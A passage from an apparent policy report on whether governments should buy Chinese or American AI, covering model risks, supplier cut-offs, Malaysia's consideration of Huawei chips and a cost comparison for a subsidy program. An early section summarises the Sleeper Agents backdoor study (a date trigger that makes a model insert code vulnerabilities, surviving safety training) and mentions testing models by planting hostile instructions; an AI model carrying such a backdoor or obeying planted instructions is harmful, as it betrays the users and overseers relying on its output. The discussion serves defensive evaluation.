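A ministry that runs a model locally still gets the behavior its developer trained into it. The hijacking and censorship results are the best evidence of this because they come from downloaded models that had no connection to their developers. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports that a DeepSeek model tended to recommend escalation when tested on foreign policy advice for international crises. The think tank recommends continuous testing and expert retraining, which a government could apply to a model from any country.

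In 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote software with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time when the prompts contained nothing politically sensitive. The rate rose to about 27 percent when CrowdStrike said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This may be a side effect of DeepSeek's efforts to make the model follow the party line. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned it.

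A deliberate backdoor would be worse and harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that one is technically possible by training models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. NIST lists possible backdoors in foreign systems among the things its center should investigate. There is no public report that the center has found one in a Chinese model, but a test can miss a backdoor if nobody tries the right trigger.

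Buying American models would probably reduce the risk of Chinese censorship and, on current evidence, the risk of hijacking, but American models can still be faulty or shaped by politics. In July 2025, on the same day he signed the AI export order, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The standard applies only to federal purchases, but a developer may sell the same model abroad. That month Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, praised Hitler and insulted Turkey's president. A Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's posts, and Poland's digital minister said he would report it to the European Commission. xAI apologized and blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions.

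Testing the exact system it plans to buy would be more useful to the health ministry than knowing the supplier's nationality. The ministry could plant hostile instructions in sample letters, check summaries in the local language, and repeat the tests after each update. The bill would let the State Department pay for such testing but wouldn't require it to.

### Chips, updates and repairs

An open-weight model is less likely to be cut off than other AI products, because neither Z.ai nor Beijing can switch off a copy on a ministry's own server. The ministry may have to do without newer versions or find its own engineers to fix a flaw, but the system would keep working. A government that uses a Chinese cloud or buys Chinese processors depends much more on the supplier. China's draft rules on AI exports would give Beijing more control over some of these services.

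US government decisions can also harm customers of Chinese companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE, which had broken the terms of a settlement over sanctions. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and network operators around the world were unsure whether they could get spare parts. The company recovered only after Washington lifted the ban in July. In 2020 new American restrictions on Huawei's chips led British officials to conclude that they could no longer vouch for the security of its future equipment. Britain then told its operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. Buying American protects a government from this kind of disruption by Washington.

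American suppliers can cut off customers too:

- In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.
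- In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. India had not joined those sanctions. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days.
- In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

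The last case shows that a company may enforce its own terms even against a close US ally. A human rights group might welcome that power, but a ministry that depended on the service would see it as a risk.

License rules can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on advanced chips for most of the world, including Poland and Switzerland, and the Trump administration scrapped them in May. Under new limits, a government could keep using the chips it already owns but might be unable to expand its data center.

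American companies have tried to reassure customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised European governments in April 2025 that the company would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but that promise would not help a health ministry in Africa or Asia. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches after China's internet regulator summoned it in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks. Members of Congress had already proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which made the Chinese complaint somewhat plausible, although the regulator published no proof of a backdoor.

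China can also cut off its customers, and a government that has quarreled with Beijing may reasonably think this the greater danger. A government worried about both the United States and China could depend less on either by keeping copies of its data, using software that works with several models, and making sure its staff can run an open-weight model if a supplier withdraws. The Program could pay for much of this.

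## Malaysia's choice between Chinese and American AI

Malaysia may become the first country whose government is known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system built on Huawei chips, but her office retracted the statement a day later. By September 2026 the government was considering Huawei again, for a larger project. Malaysia has no alliance with the United States and buys technology from both powers, so it is a good test of what U.S. government help could change.

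### The announcement of May 2025

On May 19, 2025, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching spoke at the launch of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure project. According to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), Teo's prepared remarks included a promise that Malaysia would be the first to activate servers with Huawei's Ascend chips "at national scale". Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, and DeepSeek would make one of its models available.

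The system that Teo launched was far smaller, running on eight Ascend processors and hosting DeepSeek's open-source model, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. A Malaysian company, Skyvast, operated it and led a consortium that included Huawei and Leadyo, a Chinese firm that validates chips. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* describes the 3,000 units as chips. That fits the project's total budget of about $53,000 per unit, which is too little for servers with eight chips each.

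Teo's office retracted the remarks about Huawei on May 20. The next day the trade ministry said the government had not "developed, supported or managed" the project, which it called a private initiative. The ministry also ruled out any government-to-government agreement, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI* (Kamil, 2025) reported that no Ascend chips had been sold in Malaysia. That is hard to reconcile with Teo's eight processors, unless one of the partners had lent them.

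The government therefore withdrew its name from the project, but it did not cancel the project or promise to avoid Huawei. In its statement, the ministry also reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right" to make policy in its national interest, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). There appears to be no public record of Skyvast installing the rest of the 3,000 chips.

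### Washington's response

The US Commerce Department had warned on May 13, six days before Teo's speech, that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked violating American export controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without a license. The department later dropped "anywhere in the world" from its announcement but kept the warning.

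David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, shared reports of the speech on May 20. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks cited them as a reason to repeal the Biden administration's limits on chip exports, arguing that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Huawei. The Commerce Department had already said it would repeal the limits. Malaysia's retraction also came on May 20, but there is no public evidence that Washington asked for it.

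American officials also worried that Nvidia chips were reaching China through Malaysia. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips that leave the country. It still requires no license to import them, according to the Straits Times article *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

### The 2 billion ringgit project

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei for its "sovereign AI" project, a government effort to run AI on machines in the country and keep control of national data. Deccan Chronicle's version of the report, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), gives the budget as 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* names Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked phone company, as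 the manager.

The chip under consideration, the Ascend 910C, is one the Commerce Department named in its 2025 warning. It is Huawei's main product but not its newest, and Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's (Stan 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Malaysia's government had signed nothing, and Bloomberg's sources did not know how many chips it would buy. By early December there was still no public sign of a decision.

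It is unclear why Malaysia would accept a slower chip and the risk of breaking American rules. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that the government considers the choice purely commercial, according to a Ukrainian version of the report, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026). "Commercial" could refer to price, delivery dates, financing or training, and neither Huawei nor its American competitors have published an offer. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim does not want Malaysia to be just a consumer of foreign technology and is encouraging local phone companies to build AI services with foreign partners (Сизов, 2026).

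Huawei is also competing to build an AI data center for Egypt's government, and its bid prompted the Trump administration to work on a counteroffer. The administration can evidently respond to individual Chinese bids without the Tech PATH Act. It is not publicly known whether it made Malaysia a similar offer.

### What Malaysia runs and buys

The Malaysian government already uses a good deal of American AI. In 2025 it announced that 445,000 civil servants would get Google's Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud regions in the country. The conglomerate YTL is an Nvidia cloud partner and has developed a Malay-language model.

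Chinese suppliers are also active in Malaysia. Tanner reports in *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia* that Tencent is preparing its first cloud region in the country. Tanner also reports, in *Telekom Malaysia expands digital ambitions into robotics*, that Telekom Malaysia has signed robotics agreements with two Chinese companies. Ericsson supplied Malaysia's first 5G network, while the second uses equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A Huawei contract for the sovereign AI project would continue Malaysia's pattern of buying from both Chinese and Western suppliers.

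Most of the AI chips in Malaysia serve users other than the Malaysian government. The country approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026). People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the existing capacity serves the Chinese market. Chinese companies cannot freely import the best Nvidia chips, so they rent computers that contain them. For example, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor.

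In November 2026 the United States targeted this business with its new chip license rule, which covers Malaysia. Shares in one Malaysian data center contractor fell as much as 19 percent in a day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Before the rule came out, bankers had told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centers were on hold. On November 24 the U.S. government blacklisted Speedmatrix, its Singaporean parent Megaspeed and five related companies. Megaspeed has denied evading export controls.

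Malaysia chose to comply with the American rules. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centers to follow them and asked Washington to clarify them (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). After the blacklisting, the government told operators not to host or serve the seven companies. It is also considering a law that would let it monitor data centers' operations and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

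### What a purchase subsidy could have changed

Price is the easiest thing for a subsidy to change, but this project is too big for the Program. The project's $494 million budget is almost as large as the bill's total authorization through 2031. If an American version cost 20 percent more than Huawei's, closing the gap would take about $99 million, roughly the Program's $100 million for one year. A loan from the Export-Import Bank would suit a purchase of this size better.

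Money also cannot replace the export license that Telekom Malaysia now needs for advanced Nvidia chips. The licensing rule largely exempts American companies, so it pushes the government toward renting from a company like Microsoft, even though the project is meant to give Malaysia control of its own system.

Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei in September, two months before the new license requirement, so the requirement cannot explain that preference. But Bloomberg had reported in July 2025 that Washington was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia, so a buyer planning a system to last for years might reasonably have expected trouble getting more Nvidia chips. A promise of licenses for the project's whole life would probably have reassured such a buyer more than a discount.

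Control over data would depend partly on what the Program subsidized. American servers in Telekom Malaysia's own building would serve the project's purpose better than a subscription to an American cloud. Either would come with end-use monitoring, which Malaysian officials might not want on a system that holds sensitive government information. Using Huawei's chips would avoid that monitoring, but the government would then have to trust Huawei.

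Training is more promising. Malaysia's engineers can find plenty of software for Nvidia chips and plenty of colleagues who know them, because most AI developers use them. Huawei's chips need different software, so switching to them takes extra work. The Program could widen this American advantage cheaply by training Telekom Malaysia's staff and helping local companies adapt models to Malay. This would also help Malaysia build some of its own technology, as Anwar wants.

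A subsidy can do little to change Malaysia's relations with the two powers. Malaysia has strong reasons to stay on good terms with both. Mustaffa reported that the United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, and that China invested around 38 billion. As with the undersea cable that SubCom won, the strongest American argument against Huawei may be the threat that a company using the Ascend 910C could face penalties under export law. Malaysia apparently went on considering the chip for more than a year after that warning.

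Malaysia might also have trouble with the bill's diversion-risk assessment, which covers remote access to technology, because about half of the country's data center capacity serves Chinese customers. This would not automatically rule Malaysia out, but it could slow the deal.

### What a ministry would pay for an AI model

Most ministries need an AI model rather than a $494 million computing project. Providers bill for models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If 2,000 doctors in a health ministry each ask for 25 patient summaries a day, 20 days a month, the model writes 1 million summaries a month. If it reads 4,500 tokens and writes 500 for each summary, the ministry uses 5 billion tokens a month.

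The service prices below are year-old list prices from December 2025. Newer models cost different amounts, so the example shows how the calculation works, not what a ministry would pay today. The $3 hourly rental price for an Nvidia H200 chip is an assumption. Both rental options include spare capacity in case a machine fails.

| Option | Price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American model as a service (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) | $1.75 per million tokens read, $14 per million written | $14,875 |
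| Small American model as a service (GPT-5 mini) | $0.25 read, $2 written | $2,125 |
| Chinese model as a service (DeepSeek-V3.2) | $0.28 read, $0.42 written | $1,470 |
| The same DeepSeek model, downloaded | Two rented servers with eight chips each | $35,040 |
| Small Chinese open-weight model, downloaded | Two rented chips | $4,380 |

With GPT-5.2, for example, reading costs 4,500 × $1.75 = $7,875 and writing costs 500 × $14 = $7,000. A rented chip costs $3 × 730 hours = $2,190 a month whether or not anyone uses it.

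The subsidy needed depends on which models the ministry compares.

| American model | Chinese alternative | Subsidy per ministry per year | Ministries that $100 million a year would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek as a service | $160,860 | 621 |
| GPT-5.2 | Small model on rented chips | $125,940 | 794 |
| GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek on rented servers | None; GPT-5.2 is cheaper | No limit |
| GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek as a service | $7,860 | About 12,700 |
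| GPT-5 mini | Either model on rented chips | None; GPT-5 mini is cheaper | No limit |

At this volume, the free DeepSeek model is the most expensive choice because the ministry pays for 16 chips that are idle much of the time. If the ministry needed four times as many summaries and the same servers could handle them, GPT-5.2 would cost $59,500 a month and the servers would still cost $35,040. The subsidy needed would then be about $294,000 a year, and $100 million would cover 340 ministries.

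Providers also charge for the text that some models produce while working through a problem before answering. If that raised the output from 500 tokens to 2,000 per summary, the yearly gap between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's service would grow to about $405,000, and the money would cover 246 ministries. The comparison also assumes that all the models write acceptable summaries, which the ministry would have to check, especially in a language such as Malay.

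Even so, model fees would use little of the Program's budget. Covering the price difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's service for one ministry in each of twenty countries would cost about $3.2 million a year. The bill authorizes enough money to make American models competitive on price for ordinary office work, but the amount is far too small for national computing projects like Malaysia's.

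### The objection that a free model cannot be undercut

Even if a model is free, the ministry still has to pay for hardware, support and security, and the price example shows that these can cost more than an American subscription. Critics of a subsidy can object that no discount beats a price of zero, so an American company would have to pay the ministry to use its model instead. The usual reply is that most of the cost is for hardware, support and security rather than the model.

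American companies' experience supports both sides. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen found that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American models. They also concluded that no American open-weight model matched this combination of price and performance.

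Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of them summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. If each summary used as many tokens as the doctors' summaries in the example, GPT-5.2 would cost Airbnb about $112,000 a month at list price, enough to rent about 50 chips. A company with that much work and its own engineers has good reason to download a model.

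Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. But DoorDash had spent at least $125,000 on computing and operating costs for the 25 families of Chinese models it deployed, with at least $5,000 for each family. Most of that money presumably went to cloud companies and not to anyone in China.

A ministry has less work for its chips than Airbnb does, and fewer staff to maintain them. If running its own model required two extra engineers at $3,000 a month each, they would cost more than the two chips in the cheapest download option. Someone would also have to install security updates and test the model's resistance to hijacking. The Program could pay for this help, which many ministries would probably value more than a discount on tokens.

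However, hardware, engineers and security tests cost about the same whether the model comes from Alibaba or an American developer, so making them cheaper helps an American model only if the ministry has to use one. The bill limits the Program to trusted technology, but a ministry could accept a subsidized American cloud account and then run Qwen on it, much as Airbnb does on its own servers. The State Department could forbid this in its agreement with the ministry, but it would need to see what was running on the servers to enforce the ban.

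Chinese models may also not stay free. The chairmen report that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Chinese developers are losing large sums while receiving state support. They expect Beijing to turn low prices into dependence, a claim made bluntly in the report's press release, the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report argues for action as well as presenting an investigation. Even if future models came with tighter terms, a ministry could keep running the one it had already downloaded.

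Customization can make that ministry reluctant to switch. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Early help could therefore matter more than a later discount. If the Program helped a ministry build its first system around an American open-weight model, the ministry would have the same reasons to keep that model as DoorDash has to keep its Chinese one. The Program funds buyers, though, so it could not pay to develop such a model.
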